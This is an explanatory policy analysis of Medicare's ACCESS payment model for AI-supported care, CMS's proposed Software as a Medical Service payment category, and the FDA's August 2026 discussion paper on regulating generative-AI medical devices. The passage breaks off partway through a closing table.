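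Suppose the standard deviation of yearly spending, a measure of how widely it varies, is $25,000. If 100,000 people applied and 10,000 of them went into the control group, the margin of error on the average saving would be about $520, so the evaluators could easily miss a real saving of $388. Quadrupling the number of applicants would halve the margin, and adjusting for what each person cost before applying would narrow it further.

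Another difficulty is that the control group lasts only 12 months. Lower blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes over many years, but after one year people in the control group can join ACCESS, and the two groups will start to look alike. By December 2028, the evaluators could have a full year of claims for people who applied up to about the end of 2027. A year of claims is enough to detect fewer emergency visits, but too little to measure most of the benefit of prevention.

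### What ACCESS must achieve to become permanent

The health secretary can expand ACCESS only if it passes the Innovation Center's usual test on cost and quality and expansion would not limit anyone's benefits. CMS's chief actuary must also certify separately that expansion would not increase spending, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023).

This standard is much easier to meet than Carlton's forecast. ACCESS could meet it by improving patients' health while breaking even, which would be good but not deflationary, or by saving a little money without making patients healthier. The law also doesn't require AI to have contributed to either result.

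### Why a payment doesn't prove a benefit

CMS bases a participant's payment only on whether its patients met their targets, not on how they compare with the control group. This makes the rule practical because a company can see what it has to achieve, but a patient who would have improved without any help still counts as a success.

Blood pressure can easily appear to improve when a patient's health has not, because it varies from day to day with sleep, stress, pain and the time since the last pill. A woman whose systolic pressure usually averages 145 might measure 160 on the day she joins. If she measures 145 a year later, she has met the ACCESS target of a 15-point fall, although her health has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When a programme picks people because a measurement was unusually high, their next measurements tend to be closer to their usual level.

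A simple model shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose applicants' readings average 140, with a standard deviation of 15, and a person's later reading is on average 60% as far from 140 as the first. Without any new treatment, people who start at 160 will then average 140 + (0.6 × 20), or 152, at the later reading. Their later readings will have a standard deviation of 12, so about 28% of these people will have a reading of 145 or lower and meet the target by chance.

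| First reading | ACCESS target | Average later reading with no new treatment | Share who meet the target anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Below 130 | 135 | 33% |
| 140 | Below 130 | 140 | 20% |
| 152 | 137 or lower | 147 | 20% |
| 160 | 145 or lower | 152 | 28% |
| 170 | 155 or lower | 158 | 40% |

The percentages depend on the assumed figures, and averaging several readings would reduce them. Chance alone wouldn't earn a participant full payment, since half its patients must meet all their targets. But some of the successes Medicare pays for will be due to chance, and the payment data can't show which ones.

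A success still counts if the patient gets worse after an early report, which makes it more likely that some successes are due to chance. For example, a company that gets frequent readings from a connected blood pressure cuff could report soon after a good one. CMS will continue to use later readings for monitoring, auditing and evaluation, so it should be able to see how many early successes lasted.

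If a company announces in 2027 that most of its ACCESS patients met their targets, it will therefore have shown that it earned its payments. To show that its care made those patients healthier, it would need to compare them with similar people who didn't get that care.

### Would success show that AI worked?

At an ACCESS event on 15 September, Abe Sutton, the director of the Innovation Center, described a Medicare patient in her 70s (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). During a routine technology-assisted mood check, she mentioned that she hadn't measured her blood pressure that morning. She took a reading during the call, which alerted her nurses. They encouraged her to ring her son, who lived nearby. They also restarted her blood pressure medicine and followed up until her blood pressure was normal.

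Sutton told the story to show what contact between visits can do, but it also shows how hard it will be to say what AI contributed. The medicine presumably lowered the patient's blood pressure, but she might not have restarted it without the nurses. They might not have known about the problem without the call, which a person could also have made, and the call would have been no use without a cuff at home.

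Comparing ACCESS patients with the control group can't separate the effects of these parts, because the control group gets ordinary Medicare care. If ACCESS patients do better, the evaluators will know that the whole package beat ordinary care, but not whether AI, coaching, extra drugs or closer monitoring made the difference. Comparing participating companies that use a lot of AI with those that use little wouldn't isolate the effect of AI either, because these companies also differ in their staff, their patients and how readily they prescribe.

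To measure the effect of AI, a participant would have to randomise its own patients, giving one group the usual nurses, devices and medicines and the other the same care plus the AI system. The Innovation Center's Rapid Cycle Innovation Program might help. Through it, the Center runs quick randomised trials with organisations already in its payment tests, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMS to Test ‘Outcome-Aligned Payments’ for Tech-Supported Care*. CMS could use the program to compare two versions of ACCESS care within one company.

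Medicare may not need the answer to this question for its own purposes, because an insurer that pays a fixed price for a result can let the company choose the method. The price is so low that a participant that keeps succeeding at that price is probably automating much of its work, which would be indirect evidence that AI can make good care cheaper. But Carlton made a claim about technology itself when she called ACCESS a first step towards finding out what role AI should have in managing the total cost of care, according to Fierce Healthcare. A positive result for the whole package would only partly support that claim.

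### What earlier studies have found

Some of the most impressive results so far come from organisations describing their own projects. Atlantic Health gave patients with poorly controlled diabetes or high blood pressure a chatbot that served as a 24-hour nursing assistant. It drew on about 5,000 clinical guidelines and on patients' medical records. It asked whether they were taking their medicines, checked for side effects, flagged possible prescription changes and coached them on diet and exercise.

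Within 6 to 12 months, 64% of the patients with previously uncontrolled diabetes had it under control, according to AJMC's *Accountable Care Leaders Spotlight Next Phase of AI* (2026). Their HbA1c fell by an average of 3.66 percentage points. In patients with high blood pressure, systolic pressure fell by 34 points, more than twice the reduction ACCESS requires.

These are very large changes, and regression to the mean probably can't explain all of them, especially for HbA1c, which averages blood sugar over months. But the account mentions no control group and doesn't give the number of patients. Atlantic Health also chose people whose diabetes or blood pressure was out of control, which is when later readings are most likely to improve anyway. And since the chatbot flagged medication changes, new prescriptions may explain much of the improvement.

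Two other projects described in the same article have similar problems. Duly Health and Care used a prediction model to find the patients most likely to be hospitalized and assigned nurses to them. It reported 40% fewer acute admissions and 20% lower medical costs among those who enrolled. People at their sickest often need less hospital care the following year anyway, so the figures need a comparison group.

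At Emory University, AI agents phoned patients, guided them through taking their blood pressure and recorded the readings they gave. Emory's score on an insurer's blood pressure measure rose from one star to four. Part of that rise may reflect the recording of previously missing readings rather than better blood pressure control. ACCESS partly guards against this because it does not accept self-reported blood pressure readings.

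Randomised trials have produced more modest results. In a 2024 trial, researchers tested automated text messages that reminded people with high blood pressure to check it at home. Clinicians changed medicines more often for patients with high readings, as intended, but after six months blood pressure control did not differ significantly between the groups, according to HFMA's *CMS’s new health tech initiatives hold promise but raise questions*. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, adds that relatively few products in this field have been through a randomised trial. The 2024 trial shows that a tool can change what clinicians do without measurably improving patients' health. However, text reminders are much simpler than a chatbot that can discuss side effects, so the trial is weak evidence about what newer AI can do.

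Trials of more capable systems began to appear in 2025. Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues at Johns Hopkins randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to a lifestyle programme led by either AI or human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had met goals for weight, exercise or blood sugar, they reported in the medical journal JAMA. The trial doesn't show how much either programme helped, because every patient got one or the other.

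In the same year, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot for mental health, in NEJM AI. About half of the 210 adults in the trial were put on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores among people with depression had fallen by an average of 7.9 points for those who used the chatbot and 4.2 points for those on the waiting list. The 3.7-point difference is a real benefit. But the average fall on the waiting list was close to the 5 points that count as a success under ACCESS, which suggests that many depressed patients will meet the target whatever an ACCESS participant does. The trial was too short to show whether the benefit lasts a year, and it wasn't designed around older patients.

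These trials make it reasonable to expect that some AI-supported care will help ACCESS patients, but none shows that such care lowers what an insurer spends.

### The Innovation Center's record

ACCESS also has to do better than most of the Innovation Center's earlier tests, which the center calls models. By mid-2023, evaluators had reported on 49 models that started between 2011 and 2020. Six produced statistically significant savings, and four won certification for expansion. The center spent $7.9 billion to run its models and reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion. CBO put the net cost at $5.4 billion (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding), or about 0.1% of Medicare spending. In 2010, CBO had expected the center to save money. It now expects another $1.3 billion in net costs between 2021 and 2030.

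The center had tested 70 models by the end of 2024 and committed $11.4 billion to its work, according to *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It had still expanded only four nationwide, although GAO counted 24 models under test in January 2025.

One reason for the weak savings is that most models were voluntary. Doctors and hospitals tend to join when they expect to gain, Healthcare Dive reported in its account of the CBO findings. Primary Care First, a voluntary model that paid doctors' practices in a new way, raised Medicare spending by about 1% in its first two years and didn't reduce hospital admissions. Health IT Answers' *CMMI Model Reports and Findings* suggests that the practices that joined were already performing well and had less room to improve. ACCESS is voluntary too, though its random control group should at least keep self-selection from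 distorting the comparison between patients.

Models can also save money on care but lose those savings in payments to participants. In a review of 21 Medicare models, CMS found that 14 had reduced spending before it counted those payments. Among the models that paid participants incentives, six saved money overall, six lost money and six made no notable difference. The low ACCESS payment rates should help, because smaller savings on care would cover them.

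CBO's figure may make the center look worse than it is, because it leaves out any savings from Medicare's permanent programme for accountable care organisations, whose design drew on the center's tests. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the programme saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025, its best year so far. It isn't clear how much of that the center deserves credit for. One of the center's own models for such organisations, ACO REACH, saved $988 million in 2024, up from almost $695 million the year before, according to CMS data reported in *Soon-to-expire ACO REACH generates more savings for Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). CBO also didn't try to measure the models' effect on quality, which is half of the center's purpose.

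CMS made a similar defence in 2023, when Liz Fowler, who then ran the center, said that every model had produced useful lessons about policy and operations. In March 2025, however, the present administration announced that it would end several models early and change others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments Regarding New and Existing Payment Models* (2025). CMS said the changes were meant to give models a better chance of certification.

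The closest precedent for ACCESS is the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program, one of the four that succeeded. It pays for coaching on diet and exercise for people at high risk of diabetes. It won certification in 2016, after an early evaluation found savings of about $10 million over three years. A later evaluation of the expanded programme found no sign that it had reduced Medicare's spending, and by 2021 only 4,848 people had taken part. So even if the actuary certifies ACCESS, the savings could disappear once a wider range of companies and patients joins.

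Other insurers may follow ACCESS before the actuary has assessed its results. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said at the September event that private insurers covering 165 million people had pledged to adopt payment methods in line with ACCESS, according to Payerchin.

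## When would Medicare pay for AI outside ACCESS?

A hospital that runs a program on a patient's heart scan may never see that patient again, so a yearly fee like the one in ACCESS doesn't suit this kind of software. Payment for it has to come under Medicare's ordinary rules, and at the CTA meeting Stephanie Carlton left open how those rules should treat AI. She wanted a way to distinguish software that performs a medical function and is "reasonable and necessary" for a patient's care from what a cheap general chatbot already offers.

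The distinction is difficult because the technology can be the same. Anyone can give a general chatbot their blood test results and ask what they mean, free or for a small subscription. If a company put the same model inside a clinic's software and charged Medicare $50 an answer, taxpayers would be buying something many patients already have. But $50 might be a fair price if the company had tested its version on thousands of patients, connected it to patients' records and accepted responsibility for its mistakes.

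### The reasonable-and-necessary test

The Social Security Act generally bars Medicare from paying for anything that is not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". The Act doesn't define this phrase. In its guidance to the regional contractors that process claims, CMS tells them to ask whether an item is safe and effective, whether it is still experimental, and whether it is appropriate for the patient. To be appropriate, an item must be at least as beneficial as the available alternatives.

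This test can exclude software that doesn't help patients, but it is poorly suited to excluding software that just costs too much. CMS doesn't consider cost-effectiveness when it makes national coverage decisions. In *Hays v. Sebelius* (2009), a federal appeals court also ruled that Medicare couldn't use the test to pay for an inhaled drug at the price of a cheaper alternative. Medicare had to cover the drug at the normal rate or not cover it. By the same reasoning, CMS would struggle to call a useful program unnecessary just because a chatbot does the same job for less. It would have to take the chatbot into account when it set the program's price or decided what counts as a medical service.

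The words "diagnosis or treatment" also mean that Medicare can't normally pay to screen healthy people unless Congress has allowed that kind of screening. A program that estimates heart risk may therefore qualify for a patient with chest pain but not for a healthy person who is curious.

### From FDA authorisation to a payment

Software that measures plaque, the fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, is an example of how the steps work together. A patient with chest pain has a coronary CT angiogram, a scan that shows those arteries after an injection of dye. A doctor checks the images for narrowed arteries. The software then measures the plaque in the artery walls, including plaque that doesn't yet block blood flow, which helps the doctor judge the risk of a heart attack. It uses the same images, so the patient doesn't need another scan.

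The company first needs FDA authorisation, because the software is a medical device. The software must then fit a benefit category, one of the kinds of care that Congress has told Medicare to pay for. Software has no category of its own. Medicare covers plaque software as part of a diagnostic test that a hospital provides, but an app that a patient uses alone at home isn't part of any such service. For certain mental health apps, CMS got round this by paying the clinician who supplies the app. It created billing codes for these apps for 2025 and extended them to apps for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 2026, according to an alert from the law firm WSGR.

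The next step is coverage, where the reasonable-and-necessary test applies. CMS can make one decision for the whole country, but it usually leaves the decision to regional contractors, who may disagree with each other. The hospital also needs a billing code, usually one maintained by the AMA, and Medicare must set a price for it. A product can pass every earlier step and still earn nothing, because Medicare may treat its price as already included in the payment for something else.

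CMS and the FDA have a pathway called RAPID that is meant to align their decisions. Without such coordination, a company can convince the FDA that its device works and then learn that CMS wanted different evidence, such as results in people over 65. RAPID could shorten the wait for coverage, though a covered product still needs a billing code and a price.

In July, CMS proposed to make another route harder by ending an exemption for devices that the FDA designates as breakthroughs. These devices, a growing number of which use AI, have been able to get extra hospital payments without showing that they are substantially better than the alternatives. Palmer (2026), in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*, quotes Lee Fleisher, a former CMS chief medical officer, who summarized the agency's message as "Show us the evidence." CMS may be willing to decide faster, but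 it also wants better proof before it pays extra.

### Why software is hard to price

Medicare has two main price lists for outpatient care. For doctors' services, it adds up the doctor's work, malpractice insurance and the costs of running a practice. Software has generally counted as a practice cost, and CMS estimates those costs largely from surveys done in the late 2000s. For hospital outpatient care, Medicare sorts services into groups and pays one rate for each group, based on what hospitals spend.

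Both methods work reasonably well for a nurse's time or a scanner, but badly for an algorithm, which may cost a great deal to develop and almost nothing for each additional use. WSGR also notes that physician work is the largest part of most doctors' fees. A program that entirely replaced the doctor's interpretation could therefore earn the least, even if it were the most useful.

CMS ran into this problem with software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor interpreting them. An AMA committee that advises on prices recommended counting a fee of $25 per use as a cost. CMS refused, and for 2021 it let the regional contractors set the price. For 2022 it set a national price by copying the values for the code that covers modifying a contact lens.

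Hospitals also pay for software in different ways, some per use and others through a licence or subscription. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for unlimited use of a program. If the program analyses 400 scans that year, each one costs $500, and if it analyses 4,000, each one costs $50. Because the cost per scan depends on how much the hospital uses the program, Medicare can't find the right price by asking hospitals what they spent.

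A fixed price per use then gives the hospital a reason to use the software more. At $950.50 a scan, roughly what Medicare pays for plaque analysis, the hospital would cover its licence after 211 patients, and almost all the money from each further patient would be profit. Under a per-use contract, the vendor would take more of that money and so have the same reason to encourage more scans. CMS listed these arrangements among its concerns about improper billing, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*.

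### What CMS proposed in July 2026

For 2027, CMS proposed paying for AI outside ACCESS through a category called Software as a Medical Service (SaMS). The category appeared in the proposed hospital outpatient rule on 2 July and the proposed physician rule on 14 July. CMS issued both final rules on 4 November. The SaMS codes and amounts below come from the July proposals, and the final ones may differ.

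SaMS means software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. It includes programs that analyse scans, heart tracings and eye photographs, but not billing systems, electronic records or ordinary cloud subscriptions. CMS also keeps it separate from treatment apps and from devices that monitor patients at home. It used to be called "software as a service", which in the technology industry means almost any program rented over the internet.

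The definition alone doesn't answer Carlton's question, because a general chatbot that comments on a photograph of a heart tracing arguably supports a clinical decision through algorithmic analysis. The list of 36 billing codes that CMS proposed to label as SaMS excludes the chatbot, because each code describes a specific service, such as estimating fracture risk from a particular scan. Most of these codes already existed. CMS would thus separate medical software from chatbots by whether a code describes what the software does. That is workable for now, but it leaves the hard decision about what qualifies to whoever writes the next code.

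The proposed payment category would not extend separate payment to any more of these products. Hospitals already receive separate payments for 27 of the 36 services. CMS would move 21 of them from the ordinary price groups into groups for new technology, where the other six already are. Medicare would treat the remaining nine as it does now, either including them in the payment for another service, at least in some circumstances, or not paying for them. Software that helps radiologists find suspicious areas on mammograms would still be included in the payment for another service.

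*The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, says CMS considered bundling more of the software into the hospital outpatient payment system (OPPS) but decided that doing so suddenly could interrupt patients' access. The blog calls the new arrangement a "holding pen". Aditi Joshi, a digital health consultant, told Palmer that it lets CMS pay for software without pretending that the usual method fits, and gives the agency time to collect claims data. But Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said the proposal "definitely doesn't expand" payment for AI.

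Sandalow's description seems right for 2027. The bigger change is that CMS could now identify all these services by a single label and later apply one rule to them.

### What would happen to the plaque software

The plaque software is one of the six services already in a new technology group. Each group is a price band, and Medicare pays the midpoint. The 2026 rate for plaque analysis was $950.50, the midpoint of the $901 to $1,000 band, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). Palmer's range of $21 to $900 for SaMS as a whole probably refers to the bottom of each band.

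Under the July proposal, the software would stay in its group and get a new label, "O1", on hospital claims, according to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device companies. With this label, Medicare would pay for the software separately and in full, even when the hospital bills for other services on the same day. CMS also asked whether it should pay less in that situation. Under its existing discount rule for hospital procedures, it pays for the most expensive one in full and the others at 50%.

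| How Medicare treats the plaque software | Total payment | Patient's 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 rules: separate payment | $950.50 | $190.10 |
| July proposal for 2027: same price group, new label | $950.50 | $190.10 |
| If CMS discounted it by 50% | $475.25 | $95.05 |
| If CMS bundled it with the scan | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |

The discount could matter more to vendors than anything else in the proposal, because this kind of software nearly always accompanies a scan or a test. Its effect would depend on how CMS designed it. If CMS copied the existing rule and the software cost more than the scan, the hospital would get full price for the software and half price for the scan.

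The AI Healthcare Coalition, an industry group, supports separate payment and would "strongly oppose" a large discount, its executive director Cybil Roehrenbeck told Palmer. MedPAC, the independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare, has warned that paying separately for such software could encourage overuse. Both positions have some merit. A scan on the same day doesn't make the company's software cheaper to develop, but the hospital has already been paid for the patient's visit, the equipment and the staff.

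CMS has just settled a similar argument about doctors. In July it proposed to pay half for the cheaper service when a doctor sees a patient and performs a procedure on the same day. The American Medical Association said in its *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) that it would "vigorously oppose" the cut, arguing that the prices of the most affected procedures already excluded work that overlapped with the visit. According to CMS, the final rule instead reduces the payment by 20% and applies to minor procedures. We can't tell from this what CMS will do about software, but the agency evidently thinks that services provided together should sometimes cost less, and it was willing to accept a smaller cut than it first proposed.

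### Moving some analyses out of the laboratory price list

CMS also proposed to change how it pays for ten services that analyse existing laboratory data. Some look for patterns in a patient's genes, and others use AI to examine digital images of tissue. Medicare has paid for them under its laboratory fee schedule, a third price list. CMS thinks it should pay for an algorithm in the same way whether it analyses a CT scan or laboratory results. It chose the ten services because their official code descriptions mention computer analysis but no laboratory method.

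For hospital patients, these services would move to new technology groups at close to their current prices. Future analyses of the same type would go into the same groups, according to Discoveries in Health Policy. When a doctor's practice billed for an analysis, the regional contractors would set the price, so it could vary by region.

The move would affect patients because they owe nothing for tests on the laboratory list but usually owe 20% for hospital outpatient services. In an example from MedDeviceGuide, the price of one analysis would rise from $430.17 to $450.50. The patient would owe $90.10 instead of nothing, and Medicare would pay $360.40, about $70 less than before. Many people have extra insurance that covers such costs, but those without it would pay the $90.10 themselves.

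The most expensive of the ten, an analysis of a patient's protein-coding genes, would cost at least $15,000. A fifth of that is $3,000, but Medicare caps what a patient owes for a single outpatient service at the hospital deductible, which was $1,736 in 2026. The patient's bill would therefore be less than $3,000 but still large.

The move would affect other providers through a rule called budget neutrality. When Medicare raises some prices on the doctors' or hospital outpatient list, it generally has to lower others so that the change doesn't increase total spending. The laboratory list has no such rule, so a generous price for a genetic algorithm now adds to what Medicare spends. After the move, it would come partly out of payments for other care, which would give doctors and hospitals a new reason to question the price of AI. Annie Scrimenti, a consultant who used to direct policy for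 the Association for Molecular Pathology, told Palmer that some people in the field were already angry because a few AI-only products "might have been priced a little too high".

Scrimenti worried more about quality. Medicare pays for tests on the laboratory list only if a federally certified laboratory performs them. CMS argues that an algorithm doesn't need such a laboratory once the data exist. But if the FDA doesn't review the algorithm either, it is unclear who would check that its results are correct. This seems to be the weakest part of the proposal. CMS has a good case for paying for similar algorithms in similar ways, but it could do so without dropping one quality check before another is in place.

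### What CMS left for later

CMS called the 2027 arrangement temporary and said it would develop a permanent method. It hasn't said how that method would set prices or treat new codes, or whether hospitals and doctors' offices would be paid the same amount. In the physician rule, it asked for ideas about a single approach for both settings.

It also asked how to pay for technology-supported primary care, and mentioned chatbots and programs that write doctors' notes. These products are the closest to Carlton's question, but the July proposals contain no payment for them. The nearest thing to payment is a small incentive: doctors could improve the performance score that adjusts their Medicare payments by setting up a system to govern and monitor the AI they use, including note-writing programs.

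The final physician rule creates national payment for health coaching under a doctor's general supervision, meaning the doctor needn't be present. If an AI coach can do as well as a human one, as it did in the Johns Hopkins prediabetes trial, companies will ask why Medicare pays only for the human. CMS could reply that software costs less than a human coach's time, but then it would need a way to set a fair price for the software.

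CMS also proposed to limit an existing way for companies that look after chronically ill patients to earn money from Medicare. Since 2019, Medicare has paid clinics to monitor patients through connected devices such as blood pressure cuffs, and some clinics use contractors to do this. In July, CMS proposed to cut the rates and to pay only when the clinic's own employees do the work. ACCESS would look more attractive to the contractors if they could no longer earn money this way.

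Congress could settle some of this by passing the Health Tech Investment Act, which would place FDA-authorised algorithms in new technology groups for at least five years, at prices based on costs manufacturers report. WSGR notes that the bill would leave out decision-support software that doesn't legally count as a device. It had not got past committee by July. The bill would give companies predictable income, but it would also tie Medicare for five years to prices based on the sellers' own figures, while the cost of AI may be falling quickly.

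### Payment per use or payment by results?

Payment per use is simple, and a vendor can tell investors what each sale is worth. But Medicare pays the same amount for an analysis whether or not it helps the patient. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's warning about adding AI without changing the payment system applies most directly to payment per use.

Fleisher told Palmer that CMS can't afford to pay for every AI tool separately. He thinks the agency wants doctors to use new software to save money and then share in the savings. Sandalow also sees CMS moving towards tying payment to outcomes to lower costs. Medicare already ties payment to outcomes under ACCESS.

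The method is harder to apply to a single diagnostic test. Medicare's share of the plaque analysis is $760.40. If the result let some patients avoid an invasive test that costs Medicare $3,000, the software would pay for itself if about one patient in four avoided that test, and Medicare could check this in its claims data within months. If the benefit came from preventing heart attacks that cost $25,000 each, the software would have to prevent one for about every 33 patients. Those heart attacks might be ten years away, and preventing them would also depend on the doctor prescribing the right medicine and the patient taking it. No hospital would want its payment to wait that long or depend on so much outside its control.

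CMS will probably have to keep paying per use for software like this, but it could lower the price as use grows or require evidence of fewer unnecessary tests before it renews a high rate. Payment by results suits software that helps manage blood pressure or diabetes, because the results are measurable within a year and one organisation is responsible for them.

Doctors and hospitals have financial reasons to care which method CMS chooses. The AMA already complains that Medicare's fees don't keep up with the cost of running a practice, and the July proposal would have cut the basic rate for most doctors by 1.68%. Under budget neutrality, separate payments for AI would put further pressure on those fees. Halleman (2026) reported in *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027* that hospitals protested against the final outpatient rule because it cuts billions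 from their payments for certain discounted drugs and reduces some of the extra money they get for services that doctors' offices also provide. A hospital that loses that income will have less to spend on software that Medicare doesn't pay for.

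## How does the FDA propose to judge medical devices that use generative AI?

Software that counts as a medical device usually needs FDA authorisation before Medicare will consider paying for it. The FDA hasn't yet decided what evidence it will require for devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. At the CTA meeting, Rick Abramson of the FDA said he was "absolutely confident" that the evidentiary standard for authorising these tools would change, Fierce Healthcare reported. He compared putting generative AI through the present review to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

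### How the FDA reviews medical software now

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, rarely need review before sale. Most medical software is in Class II, and its makers usually file a 510(k) submission, which shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This often requires laboratory tests or tests on stored patient data, but not a clinical trial. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, a company can use the De Novo route. Later companies can then compare their products with that device. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry the highest risk and generally need clinical trials.

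Congress excluded a lot of health software from this system, including billing and scheduling programs, many electronic records, and apps that only encourage healthy living. It also excluded some decision-support software for clinicians. To be excluded, this software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must show the basis for its recommendations clearly enough that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on it. This exclusion doesn't cover software that gives its recommendations to patients.

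Whether a product that uses generative AI is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose for which a company offers it. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. A model sold to diagnose rashes would probably be a device, but a general chatbot using the same model doesn't become one just because someone asks it about a rash.

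### Why open-ended output fits this review badly

The plaque software from the previous section takes one kind of scan and returns a set of measurements. A company can run it on a few hundred scans, compare the results with experts' measurements and get a good idea of how it will perform. But a chatbot's users can type anything, in any order, and may get different answers to the same question. The FDA says the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Its other concerns include false statements that look authentic to users, and device makers' limited knowledge of models they license from other companies.

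The 510(k) route is also difficult because there is little to compare a new generative device with. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk with patients, but a fixed protocol makes the decisions and a clinician supervises. This design avoids much of the problem because the company can test the protocol with existing methods.

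It is less clear what Abramson meant by a new standard. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), interprets the agency's plans as holding these devices to the same evidentiary standard as others. The two views are compatible if Abramson was talking about study methods. The FDA can't change the legal tests Congress set for putting a device on the market, but it has wide freedom to decide which studies satisfy them.

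### The August discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a nonbinding discussion paper with 26 questions, and took comments until 19 October under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for companies' applications. The agency also left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

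Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance following years later. But the agency began approving individual companies' plans for updating their AI as early as 2020. Companies may therefore learn the rules for generative AI from the first few products the FDA authorises, well before it publishes formal guidance.

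### Two factors: independence and harm

The FDA suggests judging each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence. At the lowest level, the software gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease, without suggesting any action. At the second, it gives information that directs an action, such as strong advice to go to an emergency department. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth it acts alone.

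More independent software isn't always riskier overall. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy ranks as low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks as high risk, though both are only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because that treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

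The FDA would judge software by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation wouldn't make it less directive. Because a conversation can begin with general information and end up telling the patient what to do, the FDA is considering whether to assess whole conversations. It might rank software for patients as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also count unnecessary alarms as harm, so a chatbot couldn't pass by telling every patient to go to hospital.

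A company can't yet work out from these two factors what it has to do. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how the factors relate to Classes I to III or how much evidence each combination would need.

### Exams, then practice

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evidence, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The agency would evaluate the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and user interface, and not just the underlying model.

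The first part is benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of standard test cases. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's intended role, and flagging uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including whether the product asks the right follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and explains things clearly. Two test whether performance holds up when users rephrase a question or speak a different dialect. The last applies only to agents and includes requirements such as stopping for a human check before an irreversible action.

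The second part is clinical confirmation, which tests the product in or close to real care. There are five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. The company runs the product on past patients' data.
2. It runs the product alongside live care but hides the output from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients and use the product.
4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
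5. The company runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the agency might compare the device with a panel of experts or with a "median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). For a product that assists a doctor, it might measure how well the doctor and the software perform together. WSGR reports that the agency is also asking whether to compare some products with the care patients would otherwise get, which may mean a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

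### Monitoring after release

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every major change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declines in performance.

Many devices will run on a model from another company, which may update it without the device maker's involvement. The FDA is considering letting model developers file confidential technical information with the agency, including commitments to notify device makers of updates. Device makers could then cite these filings in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose much.

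Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a product at one moment, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Innolitics also sells monitoring and testing work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its first point still seems right, but reviewing samples is a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose an app handles 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 100 of them, or 1 in every 1,000. If clinicians review 200 conversations chosen at random, they have only an 18% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer. They would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

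A company could improve its monitoring by selecting the riskiest conversations for review, or by using a second AI system to flag them. The FDA asks about such supervisory systems and how to check them. Even good monitoring finds a problem only after patients have encountered it, so relying on monitoring makes most sense for products whose mistakes are minor or easy to reverse.

### Where three products might fall

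The FDA's examples give a fair idea of how it might treat an app that explains test results to patients, a tool that suggests drug doses to physicians and a system that renews prescriptions by itself. The placements and evidence below are inferences from those examples.

| Product | Independence | Harm from a wrong output | Evidence it might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that explains test results | Information, but it can drift into directing action | Usually limited, severe if it misses an urgent result | Benchmarks on emergencies and clarity, then tests with ordinary users |
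| Tool that suggests a dose to a physician | Information that directs an action | Depends on the drug, severe for insulin or blood thinners | Dose calculations, shadow deployment, and tests of whether physicians catch its errors |
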